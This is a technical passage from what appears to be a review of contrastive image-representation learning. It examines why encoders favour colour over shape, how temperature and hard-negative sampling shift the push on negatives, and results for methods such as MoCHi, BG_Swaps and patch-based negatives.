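When either colour or shape is enough to solve the matching task, the loss alone may not determine which one an encoder learns. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) concludes that theories of contrastive learning must account for the network being trained. The usual explanation for encoders learning colour rather than shape is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules when more complex ones would work equally well.

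In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this for a simplified model. Each picture is a long list of numbers, and each feature is a separate direction in the space of such lists. One direction gives the class, such as dog or cat. Another gives a subclass, such as fluffy or not. The rest are irrelevant features, such as a grass or forest background, and each picture has only one. The encoder is linear, meaning it multiplies the list by a table of weights and adds a constant. The loss, which is simpler than InfoNCE, falls as the dot products of positive pairs rise and increases with the squares of the dot products of negative pairs.

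Many sets of weights reach the minimum of this loss. The input has far more dimensions than there are training pictures, so the pictures do not vary in some directions, and weights along those directions do not affect the training loss. Xue and colleagues studied the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. If the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features, this solution keeps those that vary most across the training pictures and gives the others a weight of zero. Other solutions with the same loss keep the class feature.

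Let K be the number of features and p the number of dimensions in the embedding, with p no greater than K. The minimum-norm solution almost certainly ignores class if the variance of the class feature is not among the p largest numbers in a list made up of the K feature variances and the number 1. In a simulation, Xue and colleagues set p equal to K, so the embedding had one dimension fewer than the list had numbers, and gave the class feature a variance of 0.64. They then increased the variance of one irrelevant feature. Once that variance passed 0.64, gradient descent produced weights that largely dropped the class feature.

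A larger embedding solves this problem, but Xue and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution does not encode class at any embedding size under two conditions. Almost every training picture must have its own irrelevant feature, and the augmentations must preserve that feature while slightly altering the class feature. Backgrounds in photographs come close to this case.

### How far the simplified model carries over

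In the model, a simple feature is one with a large variance. Every feature is a single direction, so a linear encoder can read class as easily as background. In a photograph, however, a weighted sum of pixel values can show that the picture is mostly yellow, but not that it contains a wing, because wings appear in different places, sizes and poses. Robinson and colleagues found that a linear readout could identify colour accurately even from a network with random weights. Real encoders therefore have a reason to use colour that the theorem leaves out, so the theorem probably understates colour's advantage over shape.

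A more serious gap is that nobody has proved that gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that in similar problems researchers still disagree about whether it favours small weights or another kind of simplicity. They do report a suggestive experiment on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They trained a network to bring together pictures from the same group, then used a readout to test whether it could still tell the 100 classes apart. Accuracy on the classes rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the training pictures) and then fell, while accuracy on the groups never dropped. The network had learned the finer distinctions and then lost them, as it would if it were drifting towards a simpler solution. But the network was explicitly trained, using labels, to ignore the differences between classes in the same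 group.

Xue and colleagues also tested the prediction about embedding size on ordinary networks. They used the method of Chen, Luo and Li to add two random bits to CIFAR-10 images, and varied the width of a ResNet-18.

| Network | Numbers in the embedding | Accuracy on the ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 32 | 34.4% |
| Narrow, with only the last block widened | 512 | 58.1% |
| Wide throughout | 512 | 72.0% |
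| Twice as wide throughout | 1,024 | 76.7% |

Widening only the last block raised accuracy by about 24 points, which supports the prediction. The network that was wide throughout had the same embedding size but did even better, so embedding size accounts for only part of the gain. A wider network would probably classify CIFAR-10 better even without the random bits, and the table does not show how much of the gain comes from reduced suppression.

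Larger embeddings do not always help. When Li and colleagues doubled SimCLR's embedding from 512 to 1,024 dimensions on their pictures of digits over photographs, digit accuracy went from 16.0% to 15.8%. Xue and colleagues also saw no benefit from a larger embedding on MNIST with 15 random bits. Xue and colleagues attribute both results to irrelevant features that are nearly unique to each picture and that the augmentations leave intact, as in their second theorem.

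Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that training may get stuck before it reaches the minimum. The best encoder with a small embedding has to leave out some information. If its vectors are lengthened with zeros, the dot products stay the same, and so does the loss. They prove that the gradient at this point is still zero, so a larger embedding does not by itself move training away from it. Moving away would also lower the loss only slightly, since at τ = 0.5 the lowest possible uniformity term is about 0.016 for vectors of 128 numbers and 0.002 for vectors of 1,024.

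The proof shows that such points exist, but not that training stops at them. Each may be a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions, and training that starts from random weights is unlikely to land on it exactly. Escaping the saddle would not guarantee that the encoder learns shape, because by Proposition 1 an encoder at the minimum can still suppress shape.

Simplicity also depends on the network and the data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks trained on collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs. With a standard activation function (the nonlinear step between layers), the networks relied mostly on the digits. Changing only that function could shift them towards either part of the collage. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) found that networks switch from simple shortcuts to more complex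 features as the training set grows, once the complex features improve predictions enough to justify the added complexity. Both studies concern training with labels. They make it unlikely that every network relies on colour for the same reason, but they do not show how much changing the activation function or enlarging the training set would help a contrastive encoder.

### Lower loss with worse shape readout

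If encoders use shortcuts to lower the loss, a lower loss may go with worse embeddings for some tasks. Robinson and colleagues looked for this pattern in two datasets. The first, Trifeature, is the set of artificial images mentioned earlier, with 100 images for each of the 1,000 combinations of colour, shape and texture. They made the second, STL-digits, from photographs in STL-10, which has ten classes of object. They divided each photograph into a three-by-three grid and copied one MNIST digit into all nine squares.

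They used SimCLR to train 33 ResNet-18 encoders on Trifeature and seven on STL-digits. On Trifeature they left out colour distortion and conversion to grey, so colour remained a reliable cue for matching views. They then correlated the encoders' losses with the errors of their linear readouts.

| Dataset | Lower loss went with better readout of | Lower loss went with worse readout of |
|---|---|---|
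| Trifeature | Colour | Shape and texture |
| STL-digits | Digit | Object in the photograph |

Wang and Isola found that encoders with better alignment and uniformity generally did better on later tasks. Robinson and colleagues conclude that this pattern depends on whether the task needs a feature that a shortcut has suppressed.

The correlations compare encoders trained at different temperatures or with different degrees of emphasis on hard negatives, so they do not show that an encoder loses information about shape as its own loss falls during training. Robinson and colleagues measured every loss at τ = 0.5 to make the values comparable, but this favours encoders trained on ordinary negatives at or near that temperature. An encoder trained at a much lower temperature minimised a different loss, and could score worse at 0.5 even if it had learned more about shape. The settings may therefore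 have produced both the lower loss and the stronger reliance on colour.

Proposition 1 does not fully explain the Trifeature result either. The dataset has only ten colours, so an encoder that used colour alone would still have a loss well above the minimum, and could lower it by learning shape or texture. Many of the encoders still represented shape and texture poorly, which suggests that the training process mattered as well as the loss.

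STL-digits provides more direct evidence that training can remove useful information. With a high temperature or little emphasis on hard negatives, the object readout was less accurate after training than with the network's initial random weights.

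## How hard negatives are chosen and how strongly they act

The temperature and the emphasis on hard negatives both change how much each negative contributes to an update. The gradient of the loss gives the size of that contribution.

### The weight of one negative

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one similarity changes. Let Z be the total of the exponentials in the InfoNCE loss:

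$$\ell = -\frac{s^+}{\tau} + \log Z, \qquad Z = e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j/\tau}$$

The similarity sᵢ of one negative appears only inside Z. Differentiating log Z gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{Z}$$

This is positive, so training lowers sᵢ and pushes the negative away from the anchor. The same calculation for the positive gives

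$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s^+} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}}{Z}$$

The pull on the positive is therefore exactly as strong as the pushes on all the negatives together. Since Z and τ are the same for every negative, one negative's share of the total push is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) derive these formulas and call the loss "hardness-aware" because a negative's weight grows exponentially with its similarity to the anchor. Increasing the similarity by 0.1 multiplies the weight by 1.2 at τ = 0.5 and by 2.7 at τ = 0.1.

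For three negatives with similarities 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the exponentials at τ = 0.5 are 4.95, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 8.67. Dividing each by the total gives the first row of the table.

| Temperature | Share at similarity 0.8 | Share at similarity 0.5 | Share at similarity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.07 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |

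In a real batch, easy negatives far outnumber hard ones, so a few hard negatives can have little effect at high temperatures. Suppose one negative has a similarity of 0.8 and 1,000 others have a similarity of 0. The hard negative has only 0.5% of the weight at τ = 0.5, but 75% at τ = 0.1 and 99% at τ = 0.07.

The shares slightly overstate how far the hardest negative moves the anchor. The anchor's vector has to stay on the sphere, so only the sideways part of each push moves it, and a negative close to the anchor pushes mostly along the anchor's own direction. The size of the sideways part is the weight multiplied by √(1 − s²). Counting only this part changes the three negatives' shares at τ = 0.5 from 57%, 31% and 12% to 47%, 37% and 16%. At τ = 0.1, the hardest negative still has 93%.

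Without hard negatives, the model may barely update. If the positive has a similarity of 0.9 and τ is 0.1, a single negative at 0.8 produces a gradient of about 2.7, while one at 0 produces a gradient of about 0.001. In each case, the gradient on the positive is equally large.

### Choosing the temperature

Wang and Liu also analysed the loss at extreme temperatures. As τ approaches 0, only the nearest negative affects the loss, which falls to zero once the positive is closer than that negative. As τ becomes very large, all negatives get equal weight, and the loss in effect adds up their similarities. An encoder trained with the zero-temperature formula learned nothing useful, and one trained with equal weights did clearly worse on later tasks than one trained with the ordinary loss.

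Keeping the equal weights but using only the most similar negatives for each anchor made the results competitive with the ordinary loss. This suggests that concentrating on hard negatives matters more than the exact exponential formula.

Lower temperatures spread the embeddings more evenly over the sphere, which helps to separate pictures. But they also concentrate the repulsion on the anchor's nearest neighbours, many of which may show the same kind of object. Wang and Liu call this the "uniformity-tolerance dilemma". *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* proposes an adaptive temperature to address it.

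Moderate temperatures often work best. In *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning*, Kalantidis, Sariyildiz and colleagues (2020) trained MoCo on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A linear readout reached 74.0% accuracy at τ = 0.07 and 75.9% at 0.2. In *Unsupervised Training of Vision Transformers with Synthetic Negatives*, Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature for a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Accuracy was 59.3% at 0.07, 61.5% at 0.1, 64.5% at 0.2 and 64.0% at 0.3.

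### Drawing hard negatives more often

Instead of changing the temperature, a researcher can change which negatives enter the loss. In their paper on hard negatives, Robinson and colleagues draw a picture x⁻ as a negative for the anchor x with probability

$$q_\beta(x^-) \propto e^{\beta s/\tau}\, p(x^-)$$

where s is the similarity of the two embeddings, p is the ordinary chance of drawing the picture, and β is the hardness parameter. (Their own formula has no τ because they build the temperature into the length of the vectors.) At β = 0 the draw is random. As β grows, similar pictures come up more often.

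Drawing negatives separately for every anchor would complicate the training program, so Robinson and colleagues keep the random batch and multiply each negative's term in the loss by e^(βs/τ), divided by the average of that factor over the batch. This takes two extra lines of code.

The loss then applies its own exponential weight. If the sampling weights stay fixed during the gradient calculation, a negative's share of the push is proportional to e^((β+1)s/τ). The next table shows the effect on the three negatives at τ = 0.5.

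| β | Chance of drawing each (similarity 0.8, 0.5, 0) | Share of the push (similarity 0.8, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 57%, 31%, 12% |
| 1 | 57%, 31%, 12% | 75%, 22%, 3% |
| 2 | 75%, 22%, 3% | 85%, 14%, 1% |

Setting β to 1 gives the negatives the same shares as halving the temperature. The two changes are not equivalent, because lowering the temperature also changes how the positive's similarity enters the loss.

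The full method also includes a correction called debiasing, which Chuang and colleagues introduced. It estimates how much same-class negatives contribute to the loss and subtracts that amount. The estimate comes from the anchor's positive and an assumed frequency for its class, so it is approximate.

Raising β further does not always help. On CIFAR-100, β = 0.5 gave better accuracy than β = 6. Robinson and colleagues also tried starting with a high β and reducing it to zero in steps during training, which made the starting value less critical.

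### The hardest possible negatives

Jiang and colleagues studied the extreme case of hard negatives, in which each encoder is given the negatives that raise its loss the most. They treated this as a min-max problem, where the goal is to find the encoder with the lowest worst-case loss. Any picture may serve as a negative for any anchor, but over all anchors together, each picture must appear as a negative as often as in random sampling.

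By their Theorem 3.1, the solutions to this problem include a constant encoder, which gives every picture the same vector. This holds for the InfoNCE loss with m negatives.

1. Take any encoder. The highest similarity a negative can have is 1, and using the anchor itself as each of its negatives achieves this. Each picture still appears as a negative as often as before, so the rule allows it.
2. The positive's similarity cannot exceed 1 either, so the positive is never closer than the negatives. The loss is then at least log(m + 1), the value for random guessing.
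3. A constant encoder gives every pair of pictures a similarity of 1. Its loss is exactly log(m + 1), whatever the negatives are.
4. No encoder can therefore have a lower worst-case loss than the constant one.

Jiang and colleagues prove the result for a wider family of losses, including the triplet loss, which compares one positive with one negative.

Any encoder that gives both views of each picture the same vector also reaches the same minimum, a worst-case loss of log(m + 1), however well it separates birds from cars. The min-max problem therefore does not favour a good encoder over a useless one. Training could not recover from the constant solution either, since every push would lie along the anchor's own direction and could not turn it.

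Robinson and colleagues reached a much more favourable result for worst-case negatives by adding two assumptions, both of which require labels. Negatives must come from other classes, and positives may be any pictures from the anchor's class. The best encoder then puts each class at a single point and spaces the points as far apart as possible. Their sampling rule approaches worst-case negatives as β grows, if it excludes same-class negatives perfectly.

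### Optimal transport

Jiang and colleagues avoid the constant solution by limiting how far the choice of negatives may depart from random sampling. They use optimal transport, a mathematical method that matches two collections while minimising a total over the matched pairs. Here it matches anchors with candidate negatives, and each pair adds half the squared distance between its vectors, or 1 − s, to the total. They forbid matching an anchor with itself or its positive.

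Minimising the cost alone would match each anchor with close neighbours. Jiang and colleagues add a penalty: a constant ε times a measure of how far the matching is from random. A large ε gives nearly random negatives and a small ε gives harder ones. The solution has the form

$$P(x^- \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{s + v(x^-)}{\epsilon}\right) p(x^-)$$

Without the term v(x⁻), this is the β rule with 1/ε in place of β/τ. At τ = 0.5, setting ε to 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. The term v(x⁻) adjusts each candidate's chances so that each picture is used as much in total as in random sampling. A picture may be close to many anchors, such as a blurred yellow one in a collection with many yellow birds. The β rule would draw it often for all of those anchors, while optimal transport limits its total use.

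The penalty restores the advantage of useful encoders over the constant encoder, whose loss stays at log(m + 1). It forces some negatives to come from farther away, so an encoder that matches views perfectly and spreads out different pictures has a lower loss.

### Synthetic negatives

Even a long queue may contain few hard negatives. Kalantidis and colleagues tracked an encoder trained with MoCo-v2 and a queue of about 16,000 embeddings. As training went on, fewer of the negatives contributed noticeably to the loss. Their method, MoCHi, makes new negatives by mixing existing embeddings.

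For each anchor, MoCHi ranks the queue by similarity and keeps the hardest negatives, for example the top 1,024. It then makes synthetic negatives by averaging pairs of these hard negatives with random weights. It makes others by averaging a hard negative with the anchor, always giving the anchor a weight below one half. MoCHi rescales each synthetic negative to length 1 and adds it to the loss. This takes little extra computation because MoCHi doesn't have to encode any more images.

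*SynCo* (Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2024) added four more ways of making negatives. The table shows all six applied to a negative n whose similarity to the anchor q is 0.5. In this example, the vectors have 128 numbers, and the two negatives in the second row have a similarity of 0.2 to each other.

| Method | Vector before rescaling | New similarity to the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Mix with the anchor | 0.25q + 0.75n | 0.69 |
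| Mix two hard negatives | 0.5n₁ + 0.5n₂ | 0.65 |
| Move away from the anchor | n + 1.25(n − q) | −0.06 |
| Add random noise | n + noise with standard deviation 0.01 | about 0.50 |
| Take a small step towards the anchor | n + 0.01q | 0.51 |
| Add 0.01 times the sign of each number in q | n + 0.01 sign(q) | about 0.56 |

Only the first two methods make this negative much harder. Moving the negative away from the anchor makes it easier, although Giakoumoglou and Stathaki count the result among their synthetic hard negatives. The noise and the small step produce near-copies of existing hard negatives. This mainly gives those negatives more weight, much as a lower temperature would.

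Later studies use the same methods on other networks. Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues applied them to vision transformers in 2025 and again in *ViTAMINS* (2026), which used 768 synthetic negatives per anchor and a queue of 4,096. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) trains encoders on images and captions, using mixing and noise to make separate negatives for each.

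### Gains in accuracy

Jiang and colleagues compared random sampling, β sampling and optimal transport using the same training program. They trained encoders for 400 epochs with batches of 512 images and measured accuracy with a linear readout.

| Dataset | Debiasing | Random (SimCLR) | β sampling | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | No | 80.2% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| STL10 | Yes | 84.3% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
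| CIFAR-10 | No | 91.0% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 91.2% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 66.6% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 67.5% | 69.3% | 69.5% |

On STL10, hard negatives added 4 to 5 points without debiasing and about 3 points with it. Debiasing alone helped almost as much as β sampling alone. β sampling and optimal transport differed too little to favour either, as their similar formulas would suggest. The table reports each method's best result, and the hard-negative methods had an extra setting to tune, so it may slightly overstate their gains.

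Hard negatives also made training faster. With β = 1, Robinson and colleagues' encoders matched SimCLR's 400-epoch performance after 60 epochs on STL10 and 125 on CIFAR-100. The researchers suggest that hard negatives keep the gradient from becoming negligible.

The benefit is smaller in some other settings. On CIFAR-10, Robinson and colleagues found a slight gain with small batches and none with larger ones. With MoCo-v2 and a queue of 65,536 negatives, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 88.08% to 88.47%.

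Synthetic negatives show a similar pattern. On ImageNet-100, MoCHi raised accuracy from 78.0% to 79.0%, averaged over at least three runs. On the full ImageNet, accuracy changed less and sometimes fell. For the transformers, the table uses the published accuracy of MoBY, the method to which both studies added synthetic negatives.

| Study | Network | Epochs | Without synthetic negatives | With them |
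|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCHi | ResNet-50 | 200 | 67.9% | 66.9% to 68.0% |
| MoCHi | ResNet-50 | 800 | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| SynCo | ResNet-50 | 200 | 67.5% | 67.9% |
| SynCo | ResNet-50 | 800 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Transformers, 2025 | DeiT-S | 300 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Transformers, 2025 | Swin-T | 300 | 75.0% | 75.2% |
| ViTAMINS, 2026 | ViT-S | 300 | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| ViTAMINS, 2026 | Swin-T | 300 | 75.0% | 75.4% |

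Gains this small are hard to distinguish from differences between laboratories. SynCo's 67.9% beats the 67.5% that Giakoumoglou and Stathaki list for MoCo-v2, but only equals what Kalantidis and colleagues got when they trained MoCo-v2 themselves. At 800 epochs, the two figures for MoCo-v2 differ by 2.1 points, more than any gain in the table.

Other measures improved more than the linear readout. Kalantidis and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders to locate objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. After 100 epochs of contrastive training, MoCHi raised average precision, a standard detection score, from 53.7 to 54.7. *ViTAMINS* also classified each picture by its ten nearest neighbours. On ViT-S, accuracy rose from 64.3% in the paper's own run of MoBY to 71.0%, though on Swin-T it rose only from 67.8% to 69.3%. Since the linear readout improved by less than a point in both cases, synthetic negatives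 may change which pictures are close together more than they change what information the embeddings hold.

Hard negatives gave no gain in accuracy over randomly chosen ones in an experiment by Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026), reported in *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*. They trained a network to find man-made objects in sonar images of the seabed, then continued training it on all the known targets and the 5,000 images of natural seabed that it most confidently mistook for targets. A control run used 5,000 randomly chosen seabed images instead.

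Over three pairs of runs, the hard negatives lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect score, by 0.0045, which is within the margin of error of 0.0119. Making more of the network trainable did not change the result. The hard negatives did bring the network's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, which the random pictures did not.

This second stage of training used labels and a classification loss, so the result is only weak evidence about contrastive training without labels. None of the selected pictures showed a target, so same-class negatives cannot explain the missing gain. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that there was no gain because the negatives were selected from data that the network had already learned almost perfectly. The pictures that were still hard for the network in that data may have differed from those that would be hard for it at new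 sites.

### Hardness depends on what the encoder represents

β sampling, optimal transport and mixing all start from similarities between the encoder's own embeddings. At the start of training, those similarities come from random weights, from which colour is already easy to read. MoCHi makes no synthetic negatives for the first 10 to 15 epochs, but after that it still relies on whatever the encoder has learned by then.

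Robinson and colleagues used an encoder trained with SimCLR to find the hardest negatives for a photograph of a monkey. The ten most similar pictures in a batch of 128 shared its browns and greens and its furry texture, and often showed animals too. Jiang and colleagues likewise saw shared colours and backgrounds among the negatives their method selected.

Suppose one encoder represents mostly colour and another mostly shape. The next table gives invented similarities to a yellow bird and the resulting shares of the push at τ = 0.5.

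| Negative | Colour encoder: similarity | Colour encoder: share | Shape encoder: similarity | Shape encoder: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another yellow bird | 0.9 | 48% | 0.9 | 48% |
| Yellow taxi | 0.7 | 32% | 0.2 | 12% |
| Crow | 0.2 | 12% | 0.7 | 32% |
| Grey lorry | 0 | 8% | 0 | 8% |

The taxi has the bird's colour but not its shape, so the colour encoder can separate the two by learning shape. The shape encoder gives more weight to the crow, which it can separate from the yellow bird by learning colour. For both encoders, the hardest negative is the other yellow bird.

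## Negatives that share the anchor's colour or background

If every negative for a yellow bird were also yellow, colour would not help an encoder find the positive. In their paper on shortcut solutions, Robinson and colleagues prove what the encoder learns in this extreme case.

### When every negative has the anchor's colour

Proposition 2 concerns training in which the anchor, its positive and all its negatives share some feature, such as colour. The shared value may change from step to step, so a yellow anchor has only yellow negatives and a blue anchor only blue ones. The limiting loss becomes

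$$L_{\text{colour}} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\left[e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\,\middle|\,\text{same colour as } x\right]\right]$$

The only change from the ordinary limiting loss is that the inner average now covers just the pictures of the anchor's colour. (The paper's appendix prints a minus sign before the logarithm, which would reward an encoder for crowding its vectors together. The formula above keeps the sign from the main text.)

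Every encoder that minimises this loss suppresses colour (Proposition 2). The earlier example of coloured blobs, where hue and shape are both angles, shows why.

1. Group the anchors by hue. Yellow anchors have only yellow negatives, so the total loss is the average, over all hues, of the ordinary limiting loss within each hue.
2. Within one hue, the loss is lowest when both views of a picture get the same vector and the pictures of that hue cover the whole circle evenly.
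3. One encoder can achieve this for every hue at once. The shape encoder does, because each hue comes in every shape.
4. Any other minimiser must achieve it too. Its yellow pictures cover the circle in exactly the same way as its blue ones, which is the definition of suppressing hue.

The result guarantees that the encoder suppresses colour, but not that shape can be recovered from its output. Consider an encoder that adds the shape and hue angles and outputs the point on the circle at that angle. For any fixed hue, the different shapes cover the circle evenly, so this encoder also minimises the loss. But for any fixed shape, the different hues also cover the circle evenly, so the encoder suppresses shape as well as hue. This can happen because the loss never compares a yellow picture with a blue one. A real network may well find shape easier to learn than such a mixture, but that depends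 on the network and does not follow from the proposition.

### Harder negatives on Trifeature

Ordinary training does not meet the proposition's condition, but hard negatives bring it closer. In a batch of 512 pictures from Trifeature, about 102 of an anchor's 1,022 negatives have its colour. Suppose an encoder relies mostly on colour and gives those 102 a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and the rest 0. The same-colour negatives then supply 40% of the push at τ = 0.5, 91% at 0.2 and 99.9% at 0.1. About one in ten of them also has the anchor's shape, so the encoder could separate most of them from the anchor by learning shape.

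Robinson and colleagues tested this by training SimCLR encoders on Trifeature with different temperatures and values of β. With a high temperature or a low β, a linear readout identified colour well but shape and texture poorly. With a low temperature or a high β, it identified shape and texture better and colour worse. Texture was easier to read than shape at every setting.

The same thing happened on STL-digits, where harder negatives improved object readout and worsened digit readout. Those results come from one run per setting. Runs on Trifeature varied more, and colour readout was especially noisy during training, so small differences between neighbouring Trifeature settings mean little. The overall reversal appeared with both τ and β, so it is unlikely to be a side effect of temperature alone.

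In this controlled setting, hard negatives weakened the colour shortcut, which is evidence against a general claim that they strengthen such shortcuts. This happened partly because colour was easy to learn, so the encoder's hard negatives were mostly pictures of the same colour, and partly because colour was independent of shape, so those pictures mostly had other shapes. In photographs, however, a picture that resembles the anchor in colour often shows the same kind of object.

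The experiment also supports the less welcome half of Proposition 2, since the encoders gained shape at the expense of colour. Robinson and colleagues conclude that changing the difficulty of the negatives trades one feature for another.

### Giving a negative the anchor's background

Hard-negative sampling works against whichever cue the encoder currently uses. If researchers already know the unwanted cue, they can instead build negatives that share it with the anchor. Ryali and colleagues did this for backgrounds with BG_Swaps, which makes two changes to MoCo-v2.

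The first change gives the anchor and the positive each a chance, typically 10 or 20%, of getting a background from another picture in the batch. One view of a bird might then have a harbour behind it and the other a brick wall, so an encoder that relied on background would put the two views too far apart.

The second change adds a negative with the anchor's background, again only some of the time. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to the anchor's object, and the program replaces them with pixels from a random photograph:

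$$x^-_{\text{matched}} = m \cdot r + (1 - m)\cdot x$$

Here x is the anchor, r is the random photograph, and m is 1 on the anchor's object and 0 elsewhere. For the yellow bird among leaves, the result might be the same leaves with a patch of harbour where the bird was.

However, the patch has the bird's outline, so under this formula the negative shares the object's silhouette as well as its background. That could discourage an encoder from using outlines. Other effects seem to have outweighed any such effect, because the encoder's shape bias rose from 28.8% to 33.4%. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when pictures combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

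Ryali and colleagues added the changes one at a time, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 220 epochs and testing it with a linear readout.

| Change to MoCo-v2 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| New backgrounds for some anchors | 68.3% |
| New backgrounds for some positives | 68.2% |
| New backgrounds for both | 69.1% |
| New backgrounds for both, plus the matched negative | 69.7% |

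The last two rows differ only in the matched negative, which accounts for 0.6 of the 2.0 points gained. The altered anchors and positives contribute more. The researchers also tried 15 combinations of how often to change backgrounds and how often to add the negative, and the negative helped in all of them, by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

It is surprising that one extra negative has any effect, given MoCo-v2's queue of 65,536 negatives. At τ = 0.2, an extra negative with a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor would supply only 0.08% of the push if all the others had a similarity of 0. This may be because the pushes from thousands of unrelated pictures point in many directions and largely cancel, while the matched negative always pushes against the use of background. Adding more matched negatives did not help in a simpler version of the method, where five gave 68.9% and one gave 68.8%.

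A related experiment by Ryali and colleagues produced negatives with matching backgrounds as a side effect. Replacing some anchors' backgrounds with plain grey barely changed accuracy, from 67.7% to 67.8%, but doing the same to positives as well raised it to 69.3%. In MoCo, positives later join the queue and serve as negatives, so an anchor on grey now had some negatives on grey. The researchers credit much of the gain to these negatives, but the positives themselves had also changed, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

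New backgrounds did not help a network trained with labels, whose accuracy was 76.4% without them and at most 76.6% with them. They also did not help a network trained to recognise how far a picture had been rotated. Ryali and colleagues suspect that new backgrounds are most useful when training compares pictures, because the network can then use background as a shortcut.

### Less dependence on background

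The improvement is larger on ImageNet-9, which tests whether an encoder's predictions change with the background. The table compares ordinary MoCo-v2 with the grey and matched versions after 220 epochs of training.

| Test pictures | MoCo-v2 | With grey backgrounds | With BG_Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.7% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Object on black | 74.4% | 81.9% | 86.1% |
| Mixed-Same | 81.8% | 84.0% | 87.9% |
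| Mixed-Rand | 70.7% | 76.3% | 84.1% |
| Background always from the next class | 67.0% | 73.0% | 82.2% |
| Background gap, in points | 11.1 | 7.7 | 3.8 |

The gap fell by about two thirds while accuracy rose on both versions used to calculate it, so the smaller gap reflects a real improvement. On Mixed-Rand, the encoder trained with BG_Swaps scored higher than the 78.9% of the network trained with labels. After 800 epochs, the gap was 4.4 points, compared with 10.0 for ordinary MoCo-v2.

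These figures do not show how much of the change came from the matched negative, because the comparison does not include a MoCo-v2 encoder trained with new backgrounds alone. BYOL, which uses no negatives, gives some idea of their effect. New backgrounds reduced its gap from 6.6 to 4.6 points in the shorter training and from 9.1 to 4.4 in the longer, so altered positives alone can remove much of the dependence on background.

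BG_Swaps also helped when labels were scarce. With labels for 1% of ImageNet, a linear readout reached 52.0% on MoCo-v2's embeddings, 54.1% on those from the version with grey backgrounds, and 56.0% on those from BG_Swaps. When embeddings depend less on background, the readout may need fewer labelled examples to learn which differences matter, though here too several changes acted together.

### Negatives made from the anchor's own patches

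In *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) changed only the negatives. They made each new negative from the anchor's own photograph, keeping its colours and textures but destroying its layout.

Ge and colleagues made negatives from each photograph in two ways. The simpler method picks a patch size between 16 and 72 pixels, cuts patches of that size from random places in the photograph and tiles them into a new picture. A photograph of a dog becomes a jumble of fur, grass and bits of face. This method is fast enough to make new negatives throughout training. The other method takes one patch from the centre and one from a random place, then uses a texture-synthesis program to grow a full picture from them. The picture is smooth, without grid lines, but the method is slow, so they made only one for each photograph.

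These negatives are much harder than ordinary ones. In a standard MoCo-v2 encoder, the average similarity to the anchor was 0.94 for positives, 0.0002 for ordinary negatives, 0.30 for patch negatives and 0.35 for texture negatives. An encoder that relied only on the arrangement of parts would have placed all the jumbled images far from the originals.

The new negative enters the InfoNCE loss as an extra term, exp(αs/τ), where s is its similarity to the anchor and α controls its strength. Because α multiplies the similarity inside the exponential, small changes in α have large effects. For example, with τ = 0.2 and 16,384 ordinary negatives at a similarity of 0, a patch negative with a similarity of 0.6 supplies 0.1% of the push away from negatives when α is 1, 5% when α is 2 and 60% when α is 3.

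The next table gives results for ImageNet-100, averaged over three runs. The encoders were trained on photographs, and the last two columns give their results on sketches and on a wider mix of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions.

| Training | Photographs | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 77.9% | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| With texture negatives, α = 2 | 77.8% | 29.1% | 33.4% |
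| With patch negatives, α = 2 | 79.4% | 31.8% | 34.8% |
| With patch negatives, α = 3 | 75.6% | 34.0% | 36.9% |

Patch negatives at α = 2 improved all three scores. Raising α to 3 further improved the score on sketches, which have little colour or natural texture, but lowered the score on photographs by almost four points. On the full ImageNet, with one run per method, the gains were smaller. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 67.9% on photographs and from 17.5% to 18.6% on sketches.

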